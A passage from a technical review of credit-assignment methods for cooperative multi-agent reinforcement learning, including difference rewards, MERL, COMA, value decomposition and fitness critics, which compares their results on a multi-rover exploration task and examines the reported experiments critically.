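With rising coupling, teams trained on D scored 56 per cent higher than teams trained on G. D is therefore still worth using at high coupling, provided the rovers have already learned enough to earn some reward.

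However, rovers can learn the wrong behavior in the early stages. At a coupling of one, D gives no reward to the second of two equally close rovers at a site, so rovers learn to keep apart, though they will later have to gather. This may have done little harm because some crowding is unavoidable with 30 rovers and eight sites. A small team might learn to spread out so thoroughly that no two rovers meet when the coupling rises to two. Enlarging the world avoids this conflict because each site requires six rovers from the beginning. Both schedules were designed by hand for this task, and both need a simulator whose rules the designer can change.

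### Remembering good moments with a fitness critic

Coupling also makes evolutionary search harder, because each policy gets only one score per episode. A rover may do everything right and still score 0 because its randomly chosen teammates went elsewhere. *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution* (Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer, 2020) replaces this score with an estimate of the policy's average score with different teammates.

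The estimate comes from a fitness critic, a neural network that each rover trains on its own past episodes. The network takes a single observation and action and predicts the score of episodes that contain such a pair, so each step gets a value even though the actual score arrives only once per episode. A policy's fitness is either the highest or the average prediction along its path.

Suppose a rover waits at the same site in ten episodes, each with a different policy, and enough teammates join it in only one, for a D of 4. Without a critic, nine of the ten policies would receive no credit, and the search might discard them. A well-trained critic would predict about 0.4 for waiting there and give all ten policies some credit, including any that reached the site by a different route. Since the rover's sensors also detect nearby rovers, the critic can learn to predict more when a few teammates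 are already in range. Its predictions can then reward partial progress toward gathering enough rovers, without a formula for G.

In the experiments, 15 rovers started near the centre of a circle with four sites on its edge, worth 10 points in total. Training lasted more than 5,000 generations, and each evolved rover received D as its score before any averaging or critic was applied.

| Training | Coupling 3 | Coupling 4 | Coupling 5 | Coupling 6 |
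|---|---|---|---|---|
| D from one episode | learned | poor | failed | failed |
| D averaged over ten episodes | learned | better | better | failed |
| D with a fitness critic | learned | learned | learned | learned |
| MADDPG | failed | failed | failed | failed |

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) is a standard method that trains each policy with a central critic. It learned the task at a coupling of one but not at any higher coupling, and Rockefeller and colleagues suspect that rewards were too rare for it to learn from.

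Taking the highest prediction worked better than taking the average. Rockefeller and colleagues attribute this to optimism, because a policy gets full credit for its most promising moment. However, the two versions also used different update rules, and the first kept 25,000 stored examples while the second kept 500, so the comparison doesn't establish whether optimism caused the improvement. A drawback of optimism is that a rover that drives through a good waiting place gets as much credit as one that stops there.

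A fitness critic can't learn from a record in which every score is 0, so the team has to succeed by accident occasionally. At a coupling of six, this is far more likely with 15 rovers than with exactly six, and Rockefeller and colleagues found that scores rose as they added rovers. A curriculum could supply the early successes that a small team lacks, though neither paper tests the combination. To reach high couplings, Khadka and colleagues instead train individual skills and teamwork under separate rewards.

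### Paying for coordinated exploration

An exploration bonus can guide a team that has never earned a reward. A common type rewards an agent for varied observations. Aydeniz and colleagues use a version called local entropy maximisation as their baseline. It gives a rover a bonus of log(d + 1), where d is the distance between its current observation and the k-th most similar one from earlier in the episode. Each rover calculates this bonus from its own observations alone, so several rovers may explore the same ground, and nothing encourages them to be at one site at the same time.

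Their counterfactual conditional likelihood (CCL) reward, published in February 2026, takes the teammates' observations into account:

r̂ᵢ = log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what rover i observes now, o₋ᵢ is what its teammates observe now, and õᵢ is what rover i observed one step earlier. The first term measures how likely the rover's current observation is, given those of its teammates. The second term uses the rover's earlier observation instead, as if it hadn't changed while the teammates moved on. The difference is meant to isolate what the rover's latest move contributed to the team's exploration.

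Nobody knows these probabilities, so Aydeniz and colleagues estimate them during central training:

1. A neural network with fixed random weights compresses each rover's observation into four numbers. The training program joins these into one record for the team.
2. It measures the distance from this record to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored records. It then repeats the measurement with rover i's previous observation substituted, and takes the larger distance as a common search radius.
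3. Looking only at rover i's four numbers, it counts the stored records within that radius of the current observation (n₁) and of the previous one (n₂).
4. The raw reward is ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₂ + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm.
5. The program reverses the sign of the raw reward, applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), to make it positive, and caps the result at 5.

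They average the estimates over k = 3, 5 and 7 to make them less erratic.

Step 5 makes the method hard to interpret. Suppose 2 stored records are close to the rover's current observation and 8 are close to its previous one. The raw reward is −1.22 and the final reward is 1.48. If the counts are swapped, the raw reward is 1.22 and the final reward is 0.26. The rover therefore earns more for an observation that is unusual for it, but according to the paper, a rover earns more when its observation is consistent with the team's joint behaviour.

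The reversed sign may still be the right one. Step 2 borrows from an estimator of mutual information, which is how much one quantity tells you about another. In that estimator, a smaller count in one agent's own part indicates a closer link with the rest. On this reading, the reversal is correct and the approximation of log p in step 4 has the wrong sign. When reimplementing the method, it would be worth trying both signs.

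Each rover receives the CCL reward at every step and the team reward at the end. In the rover simulation, Aydeniz and colleagues also multiply the CCL reward by a site's value when the rover is within observing range of that site. A third reward, the mixture, adds α times the local entropy bonus to the CCL reward before this multiplication. They trained all teams with the same actor-critic algorithm and averaged ten runs. The results are learning curves, so the comparison is in words:

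| Sites | Coupling and team size | Local entropy | CCL | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 with 6 rovers, 4 with 8, 5 with 10 | moderate | better at every coupling | learned faster, sometimes higher scores |
| One | 3 with 3 rovers, 4 with 4, 5 with 5, 6 with 6 | failed | high reward | small further gain |

The task with one site is the stronger test because the team has no spare rovers. In maps of the rovers' paths at a coupling of five, teams trained on local entropy cluster in the same areas, while teams trained on CCL spread out towards the site.

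Aydeniz and colleagues varied the weight α from 0.1 to 1. A value of 0.5 worked best when local entropy alone did moderately well, and 0.1 when local entropy alone failed. A designer would therefore need to know roughly how hard the task is before choosing α, or try several values.

The CCL experiments didn't test the site-value multiplier separately, and it could account for part of the improvement in the rover tasks. The final CCL reward is always positive. Even a rover whose observation doesn't change receives ln 2, or about 0.69, per step, multiplied by the site's value if the rover is within range. Over 50 steps beside a site worth 1, that comes to about 35, while the team reward for the one-site task is at most 1. Like D++, the bonus can therefore reward a rover for waiting alone, and because it isn't potential-based, it could change which policy is best. The one-site task requires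 rovers to stay at the site anyway, so a task with several sites of different value would be a stricter test.

There is some evidence that CCL helps without the multiplier. Aydeniz and colleagues also tested it on three tasks without site values, in which three agents cooperate against an adversary: catching it, reaching a landmark while it pushes them away, and keeping it from a landmark. CCL beat local entropy in all three. However, the experiments didn't include D++, fitness critics or a curriculum, so they don't show whether CCL is better than these older methods for handling coupling.

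Aydeniz and colleagues expect the method to become less effective as teams grow, because its density estimates become less accurate. This may already be a problem at the team sizes they tested. With ten rovers, each team record has 40 numbers, and if the memory starts empty every episode, it holds at most about 50 records. In a sample this sparse, even the nearest neighbours may not be very similar.

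## Training skills and teamwork under separate rewards

Multiagent evolutionary reinforcement learning (MERL), which Khadka and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020, never adds a rover's local reward to the team reward G, so it doesn't have to weight one against the other. One process trains rovers to drive using only the local reward, while another selects whole teams using only G. Policies from the first process regularly enter the second, where they survive only if they score well as a team.

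### One generation of MERL

MERL keeps a population of ten teams. Each team is a single neural network, with lower layers that all its rovers share and a separate output branch, or head, for each rover. A rover feeds its own observation through the shared layers and acts on the output of its own head. An eleventh network of the same shape, the gradient learner, stays outside the population. With the settings for the rover task, one generation goes as follows:

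1. Each team plays ten episodes, and its average G is its score. It also plays one extra episode with random noise added to its actions. The program stores every step of these episodes, recording each rover's observation, action, local reward and next observation. Each rover in the team has its own store, which all ten teams fill.
2. The program ranks the teams and keeps the best four unchanged. It fills the other six places through tournaments, in which the best of a few randomly drawn teams wins, and through crossover, which combines the weights of two networks. It then makes random changes to the weights of most of these six.
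3. The gradient learner draws 512 stored steps for each rover and updates its own network to increase the local reward.
4. The program copies the gradient learner's network over the weakest team. In the next generation, the copy plays for a score like any other team, and selection keeps or discards it.

The gradient learner uses TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method for continuous movements. For each stored step, it trains its critic towards the target

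y = l + γ min[Q₁(o′, a′), Q₂(o′, a′)]

where l is the local reward, o′ is the rover's next observation, and a′ is the action that the learner's current policy would take there, with a little noise. Q₁ and Q₂ are two separate estimates of the return, and using the smaller one counteracts a tendency to overestimate. Neither G nor the other rovers' actions appear in this formula, so this half of MERL is close to independent learning. The formula also works on steps that other networks produced, which is why the learner can train on the experience of all ten teams.

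The evolving teams thus pass stored experience to the gradient learner, which passes policies back to them. As the teams improve, the learner practises driving in the situations that good teams get into, though it still tries to maximise only the local reward. Khadka and colleagues also describe the gradient learner playing noisy episodes of its own, but their pseudocode omits these, so anyone reimplementing MERL has to decide whether to include them.

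### Keeping the skill and dropping the choice

In the two-rover task, the team observes both sites only if rover 1 passes up the nearer site 2 and drives to site 1. The gradient learner never learns this, because its local reward favours site 2. Its policy sends both rovers to site 2, for a G of 0.5. Once a copy of that policy enters the population, mutation and crossover produce variants of it. One variant may send rover 1 to site 1 but otherwise drive as well as before. That variant scores 1.0 and becomes one of the four teams that survive unchanged. Selection uses only G, so rover 1's lower local reward doesn't affect the variant's survival. At the end of training, the designer takes the best team from the population, so it doesn't matter that the gradient learner still sends both rovers to site 2.

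The local reward also teaches rover 2 to drive to site 2 while rover 1 is already there, even though the trip adds nothing to G at the time. Without that training, the team can get stuck with rover 1 at site 2 and rover 2 at home. When both rovers can drive to site 2, a single change by rover 1 is enough to get the team unstuck.

Khadka and colleagues compared four methods on this task:

| Method | Reward | Result |
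|---|---|---|
| TD3 | G | learned nothing useful |
| TD3 | weighted sum of G and local reward | learned to drive, but rover 1 went to site 2 |
| Plain evolution | G | settled on the greedy solution |
| MERL | local reward for the gradient learner, G for selection | observed both sites |

TD3 failed on G because an untrained team almost never reaches a site and so has nothing to learn from. The weighted sum solved that problem but still favored the nearer site. Khadka and colleagues don't give the weight for this test, and a larger weight might have made site 1 the better choice for rover 1.

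Plain evolution optimized the right objective but was unlikely to find the best solution by chance. Suppose that a random network takes either rover to site 2 once in 100 tries and takes rover 1 to site 1 once in 1,000. A random team then observes both sites about once in 100,000 tries, but it observes at least one site about once in 50. Evolution will almost certainly find a one-site team first and fill the population with its descendants. If that team has rover 1 at site 2, both rovers must change their behaviour before the team can improve.

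### Larger teams and higher coupling

The main rover experiments used couplings of one, three and seven. Khadka and colleagues compared MERL with plain evolution, with MADDPG (the central-critic method that failed above a coupling of one in the fitness-critic experiments) and with MATD3, their own version of MADDPG with TD3's improvements. The comparison with MATD3 tests whether MERL's advantage comes simply from using TD3. They trained both central-critic methods on G alone and on a mixture of the two rewards, scaled to a common range, with G given a weight of 10. They ran each method five times with different random seeds. The comparison counts every simulation step by every team in the population, so MERL gets no uncounted experience from training ten teams at once.

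MERL scored highest at all three couplings, and the other methods' scores fell quickly above a coupling of three. A higher coupling doesn't make sensing or driving harder, so the difficulty must be getting enough rovers to the same site.

Evolutionary methods often use large populations, so Khadka and colleagues also tested them with more teams and far more training at a coupling of three. They tried plain evolution with populations of 10 to 1,000, as well as evolution strategies, which repeatedly adjust one network based on the scores of many randomly altered copies.

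| Method | Best share of sites observed | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.48 | 2 million |
| Plain evolution, population of 100 | 0.3 | 100 million |
| Evolution strategies, population of 100 | 0.1 | 100 million |

MERL therefore did better with a fiftieth of the experience, which is strong evidence that the gradient learner contributes something a larger population can't replace. MERL still left about half the sites unobserved.

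At a coupling of three, the paths of six rovers trained with MERL show them forming two groups of three at the start of the episode. The groups went to different sites and observed three of the four sites in total. This was probably one of the better episodes, because a score of 0.48 would correspond to about two sites. Rovers trained with MADDPG on the mixed reward observed none. Some had learned to drive to sites but did not wait for partners, and others seemed to move at random.

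Khadka and colleagues also trained MATD3 on mixtures with a range of weights, and none of them made any progress. The weight of 10 in the main comparison came from this search. They conclude that no fixed weight works because the relative importance of the two rewards changes during training. A simpler possible explanation is that rovers almost never meet in sufficient numbers, so G is almost always zero and multiplying it by a larger weight changes nothing. The sweep can't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested only fixed weights. Khadka and colleagues describe population-based training, which adjusts such weights automatically while agents learn, as closely related to their method, but they didn't include it in the comparison.

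### When the local learner doesn't help

Khadka and colleagues recorded how often the gradient learner's copied policies survived selection, both on rovers and on three other tasks with an adversary that learns during training. If the ranking were random, 47 per cent would survive, because four teams in ten survive automatically and some of the rest are kept through tournaments.

| Task | Survival of copied policies | MERL compared with plain evolution |
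|---|---|---|
| Catching a faster prey | high throughout | better, and learned much faster |
| Hiding which landmark is the target | high at first, then falling | same final score, but learned faster |
| Rovers | high at first, then falling | much better |
| Keep-Away | almost none survived | slightly worse |

In the rover task, the early copies were useful despite the falling rate. Their driving skills spread through the population, so later copies had to compete with teams that had the same skills and better teamwork. When the prey kept learning new ways to escape, fresh policies from the gradient learner stayed useful for longer.

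Keep-Away is the clearest case against MERL. A team has to reach one of several landmarks while an adversary tries to push it away. Each agent's local reward depends on its distance from the target, and the team reward is the sum of these local rewards. Such closely related rewards didn't help, possibly because an agent that blocks the adversary can end up farther from the target while letting its teammates get closer. The team reward can then rise as that agent's own reward falls. Khadka and colleagues don't test this explanation.

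The loss in Keep-Away was small because a copied policy replaces only the weakest team and can't displace the four best. MERL still uses simulation steps on each copy that fails, and the copy takes a place in the population that could have gone to a more promising team. Khadka and colleagues suggest using the survival rate to divide computation between the two processes. In Keep-Away, this would have shifted most of the computation to evolution.

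### Replacing the local reward with exploration

MERL removes the need to choose a weight, but a designer still has to supply a useful local reward. Aydeniz (2025), in *Learning Diverse Multiagent Behaviors*, argues that individual and team objectives still conflict in MERL, mainly because good local rewards are hard to design. In his example, two rovers must sample the same rock, but each earns a higher individual reward by sampling a different one. Selection can discard such policies, but it can only choose among the behaviours that training and mutation produce.

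One response is to make the local reward independent of the task. *Entropy-Based Local Fitnesses for Evolutionary Multiagent Systems* (Aydeniz, Nickelson and Tumer, 2022) rewards agents for varied experience and leaves the team's score unchanged. *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2023) develops this into NS-MERL, which gives a rover a reward of 1/n at each step, where n is the number of times it has had its current observation during the episode. The observations counted record only whether each of the rover's eight sensors detects anything. When the rover is within range of a site, NS-MERL multiplies the reward by the site's value.

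For example, a rover that has the same observation for 40 steps earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40, or about 4.3, while one that never repeats an observation earns 40. Waiting beside a site worth 5 for the whole episode would earn about 21, so the rover still has a reason to explore. If the reward were instead for being near the closest site, a rover waiting there for partners would have no such reason to leave.

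Aydeniz and colleagues compared the two local rewards, nearness and novelty, inside MERL, using G to select the surviving teams in both cases. Three sites worth 2 lay on an inner circle, and three worth 5 lay on an outer one. They raised the coupling from one to six and used three rovers for each unit of coupling, so the largest team had 18. The nearness reward did better at couplings of one and two, where driving to the closest site is often good enough, but it failed at four, five and six. The novelty reward performed almost the same at every coupling. At a coupling of five with 15 rovers, the average team score was 0.40 with novelty and 0.05 with nearness. Maps of the rovers' positions show that rovers trained with nearness mostly stayed around the centre, while those trained with novelty spread over both circles.

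Another experiment tested the parts of the reward separately, with eight rovers and nine sites. Rewarding site values without novelty gave about the same final score as the nearness reward, and rewarding novelty without site values did better. Multiplying the two together did much better than either alone. Because the site-value multiplier made a large difference here, the similar but untested one in the group's later CCL reward is more suspect. Aydeniz and colleagues also tried multiplying the novelty reward by the difference reward D whenever D was positive. This helped in simple tasks but made little difference at high coupling, where D is rarely positive.

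The size of the advantage over MERL is uncertain. Aydeniz and colleagues say their settings are consistent with the original MERL's, but they list a critic learning rate of 0.1, which is 10,000 times the original value. If this isn't a misprint, the gradient learner with the nearness reward may have been much weaker than in the earlier experiments. The results are also averages of only five runs.

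Rewarding novelty causes other problems. Aydeniz notes that agents trained to cover as much ground as possible may ignore the risk of colliding with teammates unless the task penalises collisions. Counting how often each observation has occurred also works poorly when observations have many dimensions, because nearly every observation is then new.

In NS-MERL, a badly chosen novelty reward wastes training but can't cause a team with a low G to be selected. The CCL reward from 2026 lacks this protection because Aydeniz and colleagues add it to G and train each rover on the sum.

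### Teams with different kinds of agent

MERL's shared layers and shared critic suit identical rovers, but a rover and a drone may have different sensors and need different skills. For mixed teams, Dixit and Tumer (2022) kept the rewards separate, using local rewards to find varied behaviours and evolution to maximise the team objective. *Diversifying behaviors for learning in Asymmetric Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Gonzalez and Tumer, 2022) added a way to learn how many agents of each kind a team needs.

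The method gives each kind of agent its own population, called an island. The training program picks a policy from the island, changes its weights at random and trains the result on the local reward. It then summarises how the new policy behaves, for instance how fast it drives and how far it stays from other rovers. If no existing policy behaves similarly, the new one joins the island even if its local reward is low. Otherwise, it joins only if it earns a higher local reward than the most similar policy. On a separate "mainland", an evolutionary algorithm combines policies from all the islands into teams and selects them by team reward. Successful policies return to their islands as starting points for further search.

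This arrangement makes it easier to find a policy that gives up local reward for the team. MERL's gradient learner produces one greedy policy, which evolution has to turn into one that serves the team. An island could keep one policy that drives to the nearest site and another that goes farther, and the mainland could choose whichever the team needs. But training on the local reward may pull the second policy back towards the nearest site.

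Dixit and colleagues tested the method with teams of 20 that could include rovers, drones and communication stations. A site counted only if enough rovers visited it with a station in range, and drones could find sites that rovers might miss. When one rover was enough (a coupling of one), the method's teams visited about 80 per cent of the sites. Malthusian reinforcement learning, which adjusts the size of each population according to its success, reached about 65 per cent on its best island. MERL performed poorly. It trained faster when given the team composition that the new method had learned, but its result did not improve much.

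At the two higher couplings, only the island method learned, and it scored slightly lower at the larger one. These couplings are five and seven in the text but three and five in the graph's caption. MERL may have done poorly partly because it didn't suit the task. The drones receive an image whose size changes with their height, while the rovers receive a short list of sensor readings, and a network with shared lower layers can't process both without modification. The results are therefore better evidence for islands in mixed teams than against MERL in teams of identical rovers.

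The learned team composition also changed with the task. When rovers could find all the sites themselves, a typical team had 16 rovers. When the sites were hard to detect and each needed three rovers, the average team had nine rovers, seven drones and three stations.

Dixit and Tumer (2023), in *Learning Inter-Agent Synergies in Asymmetric Multiagent Systems*, extended the island method to several team tasks at once, each with its own mainland, because they were concerned that policies selected for one task would become too specialised for others. In their test problem, several rovers must mark a site together, several excavators must then dig there together, and a drone must be in range to report it. The team earns nothing for the site if any of these steps is missing. Islands send more policies to the tasks where those policies do well, and policies from the best teams on every task return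 to the islands. Festa, Dixit and Tumer (2024), in *Influence-Focused Asymmetric Island Model*, trained each kind of agent with an expectation of how the other kinds will behave, but tested this in a harvesting task without rovers.

### Cost and comparison with newer methods

MERL takes a lot of computation even with a small population. Ten teams with ten scoring episodes each use 100 episodes per generation, not counting the noisy ones. Running the episodes in parallel saves time but not computation, and this many trials are practical only in a simulator. The island methods add a separate training process for each kind of agent.

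The methods that MERL beat are also weak by current standards. MADDPG dates from 2017, and rover researchers have since moved to stronger algorithms. Aydeniz and colleagues trained their 2026 teams with a version of MAPPO that gives each rover a memory of earlier observations. MAPPO is a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change a policy. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites studies in which independent PPO learners with shared weights and only the team reward matched specialised credit-assignment methods on StarCraft tasks. A modern algorithm might therefore close some of the gap that Khadka and colleagues found.

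MAPPO probably wouldn't close the whole gap with MERL. In the 2026 rover task with one site and no spare rovers, MAPPO failed with only the team reward and a simple exploration bonus. But that task was different from the one MERL solved, and none of these rover studies compares the two methods directly. MERL's advantage over plain evolution is easier to trust, because MERL also uses evolutionary selection and differs mainly in its gradient learner.

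MERL also doesn't measure how much each rover contributed to G. Selection keeps or discards whole teams, so an idle rover can survive in a good team, and a useful change in one rover can be lost because a teammate changed for the worse in the same generation. The local reward gives each rover individual feedback, but only about its own skills.

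## Learning each agent's credit from a shared reward

Calculating a difference reward requires a formula or simulator that can score the team with one rover missing, and a designer may have neither. For example, if a geologist rates each finished mission, the training program can record the rating as the team reward G, but nobody can work out what the rating would have been without rover 7. The program then has to estimate each rover's credit from recorded missions, usually by training a neural network to predict team scores.

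### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) trains a central critic, Q(s, a), to predict the team's return when the agents take the joint action a in state s. The critic also gives predictions for actions that no agent took. For agent i, Castellini and colleagues write COMA's learning signal, the advantage, as

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b|s) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

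where a₋ᵢ is what the teammates did and πᵢ(b|s) is the probability that agent i picks action b. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the average predicted return over everything agent i might have done while its teammates did the same as before. COMA thus applies the aristocrat utility to the predicted return instead of the reward.

Suppose rover 2 is driving to site 2, and rover 1 picks site 1 with probability 0.2 and site 2 with probability 0.8. The critic has correctly learned that the team will earn 1 if rover 1 goes to site 1 and 0.5 if it goes to site 2. The baseline is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the advantage is +0.4 for site 1 and −0.1 for site 2. Whichever site rover 1 tries, the update makes site 1 more probable. If rover 1 learned from G instead, it would earn 0.5 for a trip to site 2, and the update would make that trip more probable. The two signals have the same average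 effect because the baseline doesn't depend on which site rover 1 picked, but COMA's signal varies less.

COMA can also credit an early action for a late reward. In the earlier example, where an agent turns left or right before any reward arrives, subtracting the average reward at each step gave the agent no reason to turn right. COMA's critic predicts the whole future return, so it estimates 1 for the right turn and 0 for the left. If the agent picks each turn half the time, the right turn has an advantage of +0.5 and the left turn has an advantage of −0.5.

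This depends on the critic accurately estimating the value of actions that the agent rarely takes. If rover 1 has seldom gone to site 1 while rover 2 was at site 2, the critic might predict 0.4 for that outcome instead of 1. The baseline is then 0.48, and the advantages are −0.08 for site 1 and +0.02 for site 2. Training then makes rover 1 choose site 1 even less often, so the critic gets fewer examples of it. Castellini and colleagues suspect that a loop of this kind explains some of COMA's poor results. The critic is also hard to train because its target includes its own prediction for the next step, which keeps changing.

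### Learning the reward function

Castellini and colleagues' method, Dr.Reinforce, uses exact difference rewards. When the reward function is unknown, a second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the team reward of the current step from the state and the joint action. This is ordinary regression on recorded rewards, so the training targets don't change as the network learns. Each agent's signal is the actual reward minus the network's average prediction over that agent's possible actions. A rover with five possible moves needs five predictions per step, regardless of team size.

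Both versions were tested on a 10 by 10 grid with as many landmarks as rovers. The team reward depended on how close the nearest rover was to each landmark, with a penalty for collisions. In a second task, predators earned a team reward whenever the prey was within one square of any of them. Each result comes from ten runs.

| Method | Three rovers | Larger rover teams | Five or eight predators |
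|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference rewards | good | good | good |
| Learned reward model | as good as exact | worse than exact, better than the rest | equal or close to exact |
| COMA | good | worse than the learned model | worse than independent learners |

The reward model's errors explain much of this pattern. When Castellini and colleagues tested its predictions on randomly drawn states and actions, the errors stayed low for the predators but grew with the number of rovers. COMA's critic was less accurate overall, especially on rovers. With many predators, however, the critic's errors were very small even though the team performed badly. It had apparently learned to predict a poor team's returns accurately, so low prediction error does not guarantee useful credit.

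In both tasks, a good move changes the reward almost immediately, so these experiments don't test cases where an early turn affects the reward only later. A model of the current step's reward has the same difficulty with those cases as the exact version. The learning rates also came from a search with three agents, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage in larger teams.

A reward model also needs rewards to learn from, and a team facing a high coupling hardly ever earns any. In their Gaussian-process paper, Dixit and colleagues make use of the model's uncertainty in this situation. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every input, and the standard deviation is large where it has seen little data. Each rover fits one to the team rewards it has received. It then estimates D++, the reward that imagines n extra partners, as

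[predicted G with the partners + α × standard deviation − actual G] / n

where α sets how optimistic the estimate is. For a lone rover at a site worth 6 with a coupling of three, exact D++ pays 6/2 = 3. An untrained model predicts a G of 0, but Dixit and colleagues let the standard deviation count for up to 1.2, so with α = 1 the rover receives 0.6. That is enough to make waiting at an unexplored site worthwhile. Once the uncertainty falls below a threshold, the rover gets only its estimated difference reward.

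At a coupling of three, this method did far better than a neural-network model of the reward and came close to exact D++. The neural network failed at every coupling above two, while the Gaussian process lost only a little performance up to a coupling of nine. (In the coupling-of-three test, the text gives ten rovers and 18 sites, but a caption gives the reverse, which would make the task easier.)

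Rovers trained with the Gaussian process even outperformed those trained with exact D++ when sites worth 5 lay on an inner ring and sites worth 15 on an outer ring. With exact D++, rovers formed teams on the inner ring and stayed there, because the team lost reward whenever one of them left. With the Gaussian process, uncertainty about the outer ring made leaving worthwhile. When Dixit and colleagues put the more valuable sites on the inner ring instead, these rovers explored the outer ring and then came back. The advantage must come from the exploration bonus, since an estimated reward can't be more accurate than the exact one. A designer who knows the reward function could add a similar bonus to exact D++.

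### Splitting the team value into individual values

Value decomposition assigns credit without estimating what would have happened without an agent. Each agent has its own network that gives a value to each of its actions, and training adjusts all the networks together until their combined output predicts the team's return. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) attributes the popularity of this approach to two methods, VDN and QMIX. VDN (value decomposition networks) adds the individual values. QMIX combines them with another network, which can use any formula as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the total. With either method, if every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets the joint action with the highest predicted return, so the agents can act separately after training.

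A sum of per-agent values can be good enough for choosing plans even when the team reward isn't such a sum. In the two-rover example, suppose the training data cover all six combinations of plans equally often. Averaged over rover 2's two plans, the team earns 0.75 when rover 1 goes to site 1, 0.5 when it goes to site 2 and 0.25 when it stays put. The best additive fit ranks rover 1's plans in that order, so under VDN rover 1 would go to site 1.

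The method has trouble when one agent's best action depends on what another does. Suppose two identical rovers earn 1 for going to different sites, A and B, and 0 for going to the same one. The table gives the fits with the smallest squared error if all four outcomes are equally common. QMIX has several equally good fits, and the table shows two of them.

| Rover 1, rover 2 | Team value | VDN | QMIX, one fit | QMIX, another fit |
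|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B, A | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |

VDN's best fit is 0.5 for every pair of site choices, which gives neither rover a reason to prefer either site. QMIX can do better, but only by luck, because fits with the same squared error, 2/3, can lead to different scores. In one, rover 1 prefers A and rover 2 prefers B, so they score 1. In another, both prefer A and score 0.

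Equal frequencies are the worst case. If rover 1 already goes to A and rover 2 to B most of the time, VDN can exactly match the reward for that combination and for the two combinations in which one rover switches sites. It does this by assigning −1 to the combination B, A, which almost never occurs. The limit therefore does the most harm early in training, before the rovers have divided the sites between them. Rovers that share one network also need different observations, or they'll always pick the same site. Methods of this family also fail on the shared-key task, described in a later section.

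### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole team reward among the agents. The calculation adds agents to an empty team one at a time and credits each with the change in G when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

For three rovers at a site worth 6 with a coupling of three, the third rover in each order gets the 6. Each rover is third in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2. Crowding the site with a fourth rover lowers each rover's Shapley value only to 1.5, whereas D falls from 6 to 0. Shapley credit gives nothing to one or two rovers waiting for a third, so it doesn't help a team make its first observation.

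It also isn't aligned with G. The fourth rover receives 1.5 even though it adds nothing. If it instead observed another site alone for a reward of 1, the team would gain 1, but the rover's own credit would fall.

A more familiar objection is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs G for every possible subset of the team, which is 1,024 subsets for ten agents and over a billion for thirty, far more than D needs. Sampling some of the orders reduces the computation but makes the credit noisier. If a learned critic supplies the values, it must also predict the results of very small teams, which may not appear in its training data.

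### Using local rewards that add up to the team reward

Sometimes the team reward is already divided among the agents who earned it. In a foraging task, for example, the program records which agents collected each piece of food. Le and Ta argue that adding such rewards together and then trying to separate them again wastes information.

Their method, released in January 2026, credits an agent with its own rewards and with each teammate's rewards from the moment it could have affected that teammate. Suppose rover A turns at step 10 and nothing it does then can reach rover B before step 25. A's update for that turn counts B's rewards only from step 25 onwards. The method is equivalent to training on local rewards if the agents never affect each other, and to training on G if they all affect each other immediately. Le and Ta prove that leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average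 update. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows with N² for N agents that never interact, compared with N³ for the ordinary method. When every agent affects all the others, both bounds grow with N⁴.

In the earlier two-token example, the method counts agent 1's loss as well as agent 2's gain, so agent 2 leaves the larger token alone because taking it would yield a total of 10 instead of 15. If the program wrongly assumed that agent 2 couldn't affect agent 1, agent 2 would take the larger token because it would count only its own reward, which would be 10 instead of 5. A missing link can therefore change what the agents learn to do, while an unnecessary link only adds noise.

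The program is rarely given these links in advance, so Le and Ta estimate them by inferring actions from their effects. One network predicts agent j's action from j's state alone. Another also receives agent i's state before and after j's action. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty about j's action by more than 10 per cent, the program treats j as having affected i.

They tested the learned links on six scenarios of the foraging task, using both independent PPO and MAPPO (PPO with a shared critic). Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, and higher is better.

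| Algorithm | Local reward | Team reward | Learned links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A hand-made rule that linked agents within two squares of each other did about as well as the learned links. In a StarCraft-like combat task, the learned links did not improve performance. Le and Ta acknowledge that their estimate ignores effects that come from an agent's position instead of its latest action. For example, it would miss the effect of a rover that blocks a narrow passage by standing still. They also acknowledge that an agent may not be able to tell from its own observations which agent is about to affect it.

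The local rewards must also add up to G, which rules out distance-based hints. There is also no obvious way to divide the value of a site with high coupling, and splitting it equally among the whole team just recreates the shared reward.

### Language models as judges of contribution

If no formula gives each agent's contribution, a language model may be able to judge it from a description. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare the situation before and after an agent's action and decide whether the action helped the team. The model judges each agent separately, so one agent's good move can't hide another's mistake. Its prompt includes the assumption that teammates will act in the best way for the team. Under this assumption, the model would credit rover 1 for going to site 1 even before rover 2 had learned to reach site 2, but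 its feedback might also leave a rover waiting for a partner that never comes.

A small network then learns to score situations in a way that fits these judgements, and the agent's reward is the change in score. If the language model picks the new situation in three of four queries, the best-fitting change is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If the answers split evenly, the change is 0. Contradictory answers therefore produce little reward instead of a misleading one.

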